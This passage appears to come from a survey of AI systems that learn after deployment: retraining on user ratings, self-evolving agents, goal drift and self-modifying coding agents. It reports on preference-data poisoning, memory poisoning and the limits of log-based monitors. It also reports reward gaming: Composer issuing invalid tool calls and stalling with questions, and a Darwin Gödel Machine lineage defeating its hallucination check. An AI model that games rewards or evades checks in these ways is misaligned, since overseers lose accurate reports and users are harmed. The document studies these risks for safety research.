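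Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations would expect two with susceptible users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little change even when all users rewarded harmful replies, and none when only 2% did.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Scores on the standard tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the model's safety.

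The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler steering, so training kept rewarding it. In the therapy-like talks, the filter recognised most harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline replies that the filter missed.

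Reading the model's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment shows that ratings from a small minority can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in real products. The simulated users' ratings were invented, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harm was not significantly greater than with one or two turns. The results count most against the idea that a few bad ratings disappear in the average, because a model that can tell users apart can treat them differently.

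### Coding models with a new version every few hours

Retraining on users' reactions looks safer in programming, because code that does not work quickly annoys people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains models on live use far more often than most model developers do. The figures below are Cursor's own, from employees' posts about its products.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the method in 2025. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. It handled over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

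0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. It needed fresh data because the calculation is valid only for the version that made the suggestions.

Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of work, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely fewer unwanted interruptions.

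By 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before release. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%.

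Composer also raised its reward in two ways that Cursor had not intended. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid tool call. As an invented example, suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task 30% of the time. An attempt with valid calls would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, whereas an invalid call would bring no penalty because the example would be discarded. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

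The second way was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor could not simply punish questions, because it wanted Composer to ask when a request was unclear. But nothing in the reward made further questions a worse choice than editing, and the share of responses containing edits was falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor says the rate then stabilised.

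Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes such tricks because people who are trying to get work done complain about them. This is persuasive for broken commands and needless questions, but complaints do not expose behaviour that users like, as OpenAI discovered. They also argue that a higher reward must mean a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward did not capture this. Users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit, but a security flaw might take months to surface.

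Frequent releases also give small losses more chances to add up, as they can in updates to medical devices. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 in a week.

### Users who steer the model on purpose

Users may also mislead a system on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up new language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and two messaging services. CNN (2016) reported that Tay was posting racist and misogynistic messages in less than a day. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack".

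Users found that the chatbot Tay, often cited as a warning about online learning, would repeat whatever they told it to. Online learning was only part of the problem, because a bot with frozen weights could have the same flaw, and freezing the weights would not prevent any of the resulting offensive messages.

A user's conversation with a current chatbot affects nobody else at first, but if the company trains the model on that user's ratings, the effects can reach everyone who uses it. Developers have tended to consider this risk low, reasoning that millions of honest ratings dilute a few malicious ones and that preference training changes a model's style more than its knowledge.

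Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*, using open models with about 7 billion weights. They simulated a single attacker who could only send prompts and rate the replies. After training on a mixture of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones, the main model was more likely to choose false statements about an invented animal and about financial news. It also wrote code with a known security weakness in 60% of open-ended tests. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes.

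The result depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not on their share of the data. In the financial test, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time with no malicious examples and 73% of the time with 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other things and do not counteract them.

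These figures come from tests where the model chose between two given answers. False facts were much harder to implant when the model had to answer freely. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were malicious, the statements about the invented animal appeared in only 16% of answers. The effects were also weaker with a second training method. Commercial developers may filter ratings in ways the study could not test, and their models are much larger. Insecure code is the more worrying result, because the model could already write both safe and unsafe code, and training only had to make the unsafe version more likely.

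If the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share of the training data, collecting more honest ratings is a poor defence. Limiting how many examples each account can contribute should work better, though an attacker could open many accounts. Agents that store notes between tasks face a similar danger even without retraining, since someone can corrupt the notes.

### New checks before release

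A few days after withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try some models early. These measures address the faults OpenAI had found, but it published no results with them showing that the new tests would catch a sycophantic model.

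Meta adopted a numerical limit after version 12 of its chat model learned to score well on one reward model without becoming more engaging to people. Before releasing a version, Meta measures how often a reward model rates the new version's replies higher than the old one's. The reward model based on public conversations rated version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, but the one based on internal test conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the trial with real users, the number of people chatting hardly changed and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9%.

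Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two figures as a warning and try to keep both below 65%, ideally around 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. In version 14, breadth of use rose 8.8% and depth rose 11.2%. This is the best published evidence for any of these checks, but it comes from only one failed version and three successful ones. Meta chose the limit after seeing version 12, and changed its training data and its instructions to annotators at about the same time. Meta also measured success by engagement, so the limit could not have caught flattery that kept people chatting.

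Cursor runs its tests before every release and says it holds back versions that do significantly worse. It says monitoring revealed the fall in Composer's edits, but does not say whether the tests would have found it. OpenAI also recognised its mistake only after release. Both companies could recover quickly because they were monitoring their models in use. OpenAI also had an older version to return to, though this could not undo the advice people had received over those four days.

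Williams and colleagues recommend examining flagged conversations from the training data, because targeted behaviour may appear only with the kinds of users who rewarded it. This seems the best of the checks described here for finding harm to a small group, though their own filter missed the subtler cases. An outside auditor who has only the finished model could not do this check, because only the company has those conversations.

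## Language-model agents that learn from their own experience

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor test each retrained model before they release it, though the tests can miss problems. But some agents change between tasks, without a new release or an engineer's involvement. A shop's customer-service agent might save a note after every conversation, recording what it did and how the customer rated it, and read the most relevant notes before it answers the next customer. The model's weights stay the same, but after a month the agent can behave quite differently from the one the shop tested.

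Researchers call such programs self-evolving agents. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this kind of learning affects safety. They use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that come from the agent's own learning and can happen without an attacker. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

### Five places where experience accumulates

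An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, and experience can change either.

- Context: at every step the model rereads the record of the present task, so its earlier actions influence its later ones. This influence ends with the task.
- Memory: the agent consults its notes on past cases, as the shop's agent does.
- Tools: the agent writes a small program for one job, or downloads one, and keeps it for later jobs.
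- Workflow: software tries different sequences of steps, such as drafting, reviewing and choosing between drafts, and keeps the sequence that scores best.
- Weights: the model sets itself exercises, and training makes the answers that worked more likely.

Shao and colleagues tested all of these except the context, which is where most experiments on goal drift look.

### How one refund becomes a habit

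In one test, a customer asks a service agent what the exchange policy is, and the agent issues a refund. Its instructions define a successful conversation as one that the customer rates at 90 or more. Its memory contains logs of earlier conversations and the success rate of each available action, which is highest for refunds.

Some invented numbers show how little experience this takes. Suppose explaining the policy has earned a rating of 90 in 14 of 20 conversations, or 70%. The agent then grants one refund to a customer with no good claim, who is delighted. Refunds now have a success rate of 100%, so they rank first. A more careful formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count:

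explaining: (14 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 68%

refunding: (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 67%

Explaining still scores slightly higher than refunding, but a second happy customer raises refunding's score to 75% and puts it ahead. Better statistics only delay the switch to refunding, because customers do like refunds. The rating leaves out what the refund costs the shop, so more data makes the wrong policy look more certain.

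Shao and colleagues simulated this process over 100 conversations, with language models playing the customer and the rater. They tested the agent on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. A shop that tested this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, though the exact round means little because the simulation covered only one model in one business.

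The researchers call the refunds goal drift. That label seems wrong here, because the instructions asked for ratings of 90 and the agent pursued them. The shop had stated its goal badly, and the agent learned from experience how to exploit the mistake.

They also wrote 40 cases by hand, divided equally between sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model six past experiences, three successful and three unsuccessful, followed by a new request. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without memory, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. The models varied widely. In the run that human judges also checked, the judge model marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 answers unsafe and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When a test user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to go to an emergency room and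 explained that safety had to override the low ratings such advice had received. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved safely in every finance case but in none of the customer-service cases.

The researchers designed these memories to mislead, so the 71.8% shows how readily models follow a bad record, not how often real experience produces one.

### Harmless experience that weakens refusals

Memories of ordinary work can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent, SE-Agent, work through 50 software problems three times and store the strategies that had succeeded. Before and after this, they tested it on 160 requests for malicious software from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The share of requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its success rate on software problems rose from 46% to 60%, so a developer who tracked only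 that figure would have seen an improvement.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same effect in agents that browse the web and agents that act in simulated physical settings. Experience from harmless tasks alone made the agents less safe in risky situations. This is because their memories contained examples of carrying out tasks but none of refusing them, which favoured acting over refusing.

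Zhao and colleagues gave agents a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks and found that also storing refusals reduced the loss of safety, but the agents then refused tasks they should have done. If the shop's agent stores a note about turning down a fraudulent claim, it might later turn down an honest customer whose message sounds similar. So besides storing refusals, the agent needs to record why it refused and recognise when that reason does not apply.

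The SE-Agent test changed the agent's instructions along with its memory, so it cannot separate their effects. The later instructions encouraged the agent to use its stored strategies to complete the current task, which may itself have discouraged refusals. Giving the agent the same instructions with irrelevant notes would show how much of the 45-point fall came from the memories.

Memory also gives outsiders a way to influence an agent. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an entry that the agent will later retrieve and trust, for instance through a message, a web page or a false rating. The attacker needs no access to the weights, and the entry can keep affecting the agent long after the conversation that created it. If one lucky refund can change an agent's behaviour, a few planted entries might too, although Shao and colleagues did not test this. They recommend logging every change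 an agent makes to itself and keeping earlier versions to return to. The operator needs to know when the bad entry arrived to choose the right version, so each entry should record its date and origin.

### Self-training, tools and workflows

To test self-training, Shao and colleagues examined models from Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding exercises, solves them and learns from the results. They tested four models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, on three general safety benchmarks before and after this training. Safety scores fell in all twelve comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. Before training, the two models specialised in code refused about a third of the malicious requests in RedCode-Gen; afterwards they refused 0.6% and 5.0%. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the service agent had collapsed suddenly.

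The exercises contained nothing harmful. In a follow-up, the researchers trained one of the coding models to imitate its own correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Its safe rate on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that pressure to perform well may erode safety training even when the data are clean. The comparison fits that view but does not isolate the cause, because the two methods differ in many ways.

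The tested models are also weak baselines because they were base versions, which have not had most of the safety training that a released chatbot receives. Even before self-training, they gave unsafe answers to about a third of HarmBench requests. Stronger safeguards might hold up better under self-training, or they might leave more room for decline, as they did in SE-Agent.

A different computer-use agent with a similar name, SEAgent, learned from exercises that another model set for it. After this training, the share of 140 risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of the increase may be due to greater skill, since a more capable agent can complete more tasks, including harmful ones, and its success rate with one code editor had risen from 13.0% to 40.5%. But greater skill does not explain why it stopped refusing some tasks. For example, it declined before training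 to insert a frightening picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but went ahead after training.

The researchers tested tools in 25 pairs of tasks. The agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. It then faced a similar job with a hidden hazard, such as an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, 65.5% of attempts ended unsafely. In 34.5% of attempts the saved tool itself was faulty, and in the other 31% the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. These results measure how risky the tools are. Finding out whether experience made the agents worse would require comparing them with agents that write new code each time.

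The agents did even worse with tools from the internet. Given 371 samples of popular software with malicious code hidden inside, the most cautious of six models declined to package only 7.3%. But the researchers had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to treat its code as a reference. When the researchers asked for a safety check, two models declined 69.0% and 68.5%. Much of the original failure therefore reflected the instructions, though these two models still accepted nearly a third of the infected projects.

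In the workflow test, software called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps a model follows to write code. The best version made three independent attempts at each problem and selected one, which raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. But it also cut refusals of malicious requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, and the selector always prefers working code to a refusal, the whole system refuses only when all three attempts do:

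0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

This is close to the observed figure, though partly by luck, since attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome. No component became less safe, but the selector favoured more complete answers, and refusals are the least complete.

### How far the remedies restored safety

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the self-trained model short safety training with 1,000 examples. They told the agent with memories to treat its memories as references and decide independently. In the workflow, they asked the selector to avoid harmful solutions.

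| Change | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training (7-billion base model) | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

None of these remedies restored the original level of safety, and the best recovery came where safety had fallen least. The instruction about memories lowered the unsafe share in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4% and did not reduce SE-Agent's success on software problems. The researchers proposed scanning each tool an agent writes before saving it and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

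Refusal rates depend on the test set-up as well as on learning. Before it had learned anything in either test, the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 36.3% of the malicious requests in the workflow test and 46.3% in a memory test. The test conditions alone therefore made a difference of ten points. The falls to 5.6% and 11.9% are too large for the test conditions to explain, but small differences between agents are not informative.

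### Goal drift during one long task

An agent can also drift within a single task, without stored memory or training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions give it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it owns. Each stock serves only one of these goals, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent receives news and emails that favour the goal it was not given but contain no order to change it.

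The researchers compared each run with an undisturbed one:

drift = (share of budget invested in line with the goal, undisturbed) − (same share, under pressure)

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since many fund managers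 told to make a profit would still respond to investors who complained about pollution.

In a harder test, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch back to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This imitates a real danger, that an agent starts to treat a means as an end. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters, with further pressure towards profit, it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. The other models also did worse at selling than at buying. Without the added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but it failed to sell more of the wrong ones the longer it had pursued profit.

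Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, the agents usually drifted far less, so the length of the record was not the main problem. They also tried keeping the incoming messages but replacing the agent's own replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

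### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading test in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It used a measure that returns to zero if the agent recovers:

drift = ½ − ½ × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings)/total budget

An agent with 70% of its money in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and 10% in cash scores 0.25. Under the explicit instructions, the newer models' scores stayed at or near zero for all 30 quarters, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

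The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

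When companies pass work from a cheap model to a stronger one, the stronger model may inherit the cheap one's mistakes along with its notes. However, the test of a takeover under pressure used only one history, from GPT-4o mini, so nobody knows how typical it was.

The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered completely from a history of drift. However, a drift score cannot distinguish a model that carelessly disobeys its instructions from one that moves a dying patient up the queue for reasons its developers might endorse.

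### A changed objective or a failure to follow instructions

Arike and colleagues deliberately studied behaviour without making claims about what happens inside the models. Their drift scores therefore don't distinguish an agent that has adopted a new objective from one that still has the old objective but pursues it badly.

The best evidence that a model has adopted a new objective comes from asking it what its goal is. At the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini's stated goal departed from its instructions in a large majority of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's never did. Across the models, these answers closely matched the measured drift. But a model can read the record of its own trades when it answers, so it may only be describing what it has just done.

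Other results look more like lapses than changes of objective. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, most models with a long inherited history correctly identified the new goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but did not sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the instructions explicitly included existing holdings in the budget, which a model that had adopted a different objective would have had no reason to do. The random-text experiment also suggests lapses, because an agent that copies meaningless replies gets the maximum drift score without seeming to have adopted a new objective.

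Failure to prioritize system instructions over user messages does not fully explain drift. When the two openly conflicted, Qwen3-235B followed the system instructions more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the worst at resisting the influence of an inherited history. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user instead, but it switched promptly when the researchers rewrote its system instructions halfway through a run.

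*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift in another way, into commitment drift and binding drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the model reads at later steps. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns. If a service agent owes a customer a refund for a teapot, forgetting the refund is commitment drift, and refunding a kettle instead is binding drift. Repeating the goal would help in the first case and checking the order number would help in the second, so an engineer can't choose the right repair from a single drift score.

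On present evidence, most measured drift within a task looks like imitation of the record and incomplete execution. Such drift is easier to repair because an engineer can restart the agent with a clean record and the original goal. A restart would not help if the change were in the weights or in a memory that the agent reads again.

These trading results all come from an artificial world with two goals and an obviously correct action. Real agents face less clear choices, but usually less relentless pressure. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the 2026 results suggest that they show much less of the original effect. However, the takeover tests show that passing the old test does not establish that a model resists drift.

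### What a record can't show

Operators usually look for drift in an agent's logs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) argues that some drift cannot be certified this way, however good the monitor.

Suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it can reach only through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. In one run the alias leads to service A, and in the other it leads to service B. The agent issues the same commands and receives the same replies, so both runs leave the same record. The proof takes three steps:

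1. A monitor that reads only the record receives identical input from the two runs.
2. It therefore gives the same verdict on both.
3. The agent met the goal in one run and missed it in the other, so one verdict is wrong.

An authenticated identity for the service would help because it distinguishes the runs, whereas adding monitors that all read the same record would not.

The logic is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of runs can occur, which Li and colleagues say engineers have to establish for each deployment. No such pair can occur in the trading simulation, because the record lists every purchase and the simulator supplies accurate data on each company. Nor can one occur with a mathematical proof that software can check line by line. In the shop, the record is enough to show that the agent refunded someone who had only asked about the exchange policy. But if the shop refunds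 broken teapots, and two customers send the same message when one of their teapots is intact, the record isn't enough to tell whether a refund was correct.

The example also stretches the word "drift". In both runs the agent has the same instructions and takes the same actions, and only the alias differs. Li and colleagues count this as drift because they define the agent's working goal by what its internal representation refers to in the world. Here, "drift" means a change in the objective itself, and in that narrower sense the agent has been misdirected but has not drifted. The proof shows that a record may not establish whether an agent met its goal. This is a serious limit in practice, but it does not show that we can't tell whether the agent's objective changed.

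The missing information can come from a sensor, a trusted database or an automatic test, so the proof also does not require a human checker. Li and colleagues argue for human judgment from a separate premise, that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise the goal.

### What statistics and checkpoints can still give

The argument rules out a monitor that is right about every possible run, but a shop can manage with one that is sometimes wrong. If refunds normally follow 5% of conversations, the shop would expect about 10 in the next 200. Seeing 24 would be very unlikely by chance, so an alarm on the refund rate would catch a change like the one at round 60. The shop would then have to check whether the agent had changed or the refunds had another cause, such as a crate of teapots broken in delivery.

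Checking a random sample against outside evidence gives a firmer result. Suppose the shop asks 100 randomly chosen customers to return the broken goods, and all 100 claims prove genuine. If 3% of refunds were improper, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

so the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. This holds only for the period the sample covers. Last month's sample says little about an agent that changed its habits yesterday.

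Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will keep its goal forever. An engineer can still check a limited number of steps, but must choose how often to check. If each step has at least a probability p of being right when all earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least p^L. With p = 0.95, this bound stays above one half for up to 13 steps, since 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51. Checking a 100-step task every 13 steps and once at the end takes eight checks. If each check finds and repairs at least 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

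The value of p is hard to know because it has to hold for every history the agent might have, and agents in the trading experiments drifted more after longer histories. An agent with a memory also starts each task with different notes, so a value of p measured in January may be wrong by March. The operator would have to measure p again as the memory grows, against evidence the agent did not produce itself.

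## Agents that repair or rewrite their own code

Saved notes change how an agent uses its program, but not the program itself. Systems that change a program's code while it is in use existed before language models were available. In *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009), Perkins, Kim and colleagues presented ClearView, which repaired security faults in running Windows programs without human help or access to their source code.

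### How ClearView found a repair

ClearView worked in five steps:

1. Learn. While the program ran normally, ClearView recorded properties that always held at a given instruction, such as "this length is at least 1" or "this call always goes to one of these functions".
2. Detect. Monitors looked for two kinds of failure, writing outside an allotted block of memory and jumping to code that the program should not run. When a monitor found one, it stopped the program.
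3. Diagnose. ClearView checked the learned properties near the point of failure and waited for the failure to recur. It looked for properties that held in every normal run but broke when the program failed.
4. Patch. It wrote small changes that forced such a property to hold, for instance by resetting a number or skipping a function call.
5. Evaluate. It tried the patches one at a time and scored each by its successes minus its failures, with a bonus for a patch that had never failed. A patch counted as a success if the program ran for ten seconds without failing or crashing, and lost that status if the program failed later.

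DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid the company Sparta to attack ClearView. In February 2008, eleven Sparta engineers tried ten exploits (inputs that take advantage of a security fault) on a version of the Firefox browser protected by ClearView. They had ClearView's source code and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. ClearView blocked all ten attacks, and for seven of them it also found a patch that let Firefox keep working. Two more patches succeeded after the exercise, one with a changed setting and one with more learning data.

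ClearView took 4.9 minutes on average to produce a working patch, whereas Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for human developers. The attackers also loaded 57 ordinary web pages in the patched and unpatched browsers and found no difference. But ClearView's developers had chosen the twelve pages it learned from because those pages exercised parts of Firefox related to known faults, and it could repair only failures that its monitors detected.

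### Why a learned property is not a requirement

One exploit made Firefox calculate a negative length for a piece of text. ClearView had learned from twelve pages that this length was always at least 1, so its patch changed any smaller value to 1. Firefox's developers fixed the same fault with a check for negative lengths. Their check allows a length of 0, which occurs when the text is empty, but ClearView's patch would change it to 1.

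The learned property describes what happened on twelve pages, but a requirement must also cover pages that nobody has loaded yet. More learning data would probably have included an empty text and corrected the property, but data from normal runs cannot show whether a value that never occurred is forbidden or only rare.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, later judged at least four of ClearView's nine successful patches to be correct. Martin Rinard worked on both this analysis and ClearView. The other patches were still useful, because ClearView's aim was to keep the program running through an attack, and in some cases it is unclear what the correct output for a malicious page would be.

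### A proof or a test score

ClearView repaired other programs and left its own code alone. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes a change once it has proved that the change increases its expected utility, a number that expresses how well it achieves its goal. It must therefore prove that

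expected utility with the change > expected utility without it

A program that follows this rule never accepts a change because of a lucky test. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new tool for running tests ought to help a programming agent, but it may confuse it in projects that work differently. Whether the tool helps depends on how a particular language model reacts to it, which nobody can derive from axioms. Even a valid proof would cover only the stated goal and the assumed description of the world, and either could be wrong.

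The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. It starts from one simple agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system can rewrite the Python code but not the model's weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version, the chance is proportional to score/(1 + children). An agent that scores 40% and has four children then gets 0.08, while one that scores 30% and has one child gets 0.15 and is more likely to be chosen.
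2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. The others attempt 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent that scores over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
4. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

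An agent's test score therefore affects how many descendants it has, but not whether it survives. Keeping weaker agents proved useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

### What the reported gains amount to

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agents' success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace single passages, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

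These figures are now mainly of historical value, because OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes the audit behind this statement, which examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The rise from 20% to 50% is still informative, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests.

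Tests on tasks not used in the search are better evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against the original agent's 20%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Polyglot agent a stronger language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its advantage over the original agent shrank to 1.2 points. Many of the improvements seem to have compensated for weaknesses of the model used in the search, although Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the improvements carry over between models.

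Only part of the gain came from self-improvement. When the original agent wrote every change, so that the editor never improved, the best result on SWE-bench was 39%, which accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained. When the system always built on its latest version and kept no archive, it reached only 23%.

### Containment, and a check that an agent defeated

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they could not change the host computer, with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The archive recorded every change, so people could trace a fault to the version that introduced it. The researchers found no evidence of malicious behaviour and did not use the resulting agents for real work.

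A sandbox does not make the score reliable, though. In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. One lineage raised its score by defeating the check meant to detect hallucination, without fixing the problem. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to avoid penalties through invalid tool calls, although it did so through changes to its weights in training rather than to its code.

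Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-modifying agent a part that it cannot modify, which evaluates the rest and can stop the agent. This would protect the check's code, but the agent could still mislead the check if it could influence the information the check reads, for example by altering a record.

### Systems that change more of themselves

Later systems have made editable some of what the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents (2026) and the earlier Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more:

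- The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be valuable if its descendants do well. This addresses a weak assumption in the Darwin Gödel Machine, that the best programmer is also the best at improving itself.
- Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a task. This leaves no separate testing stage between a change and its first use.

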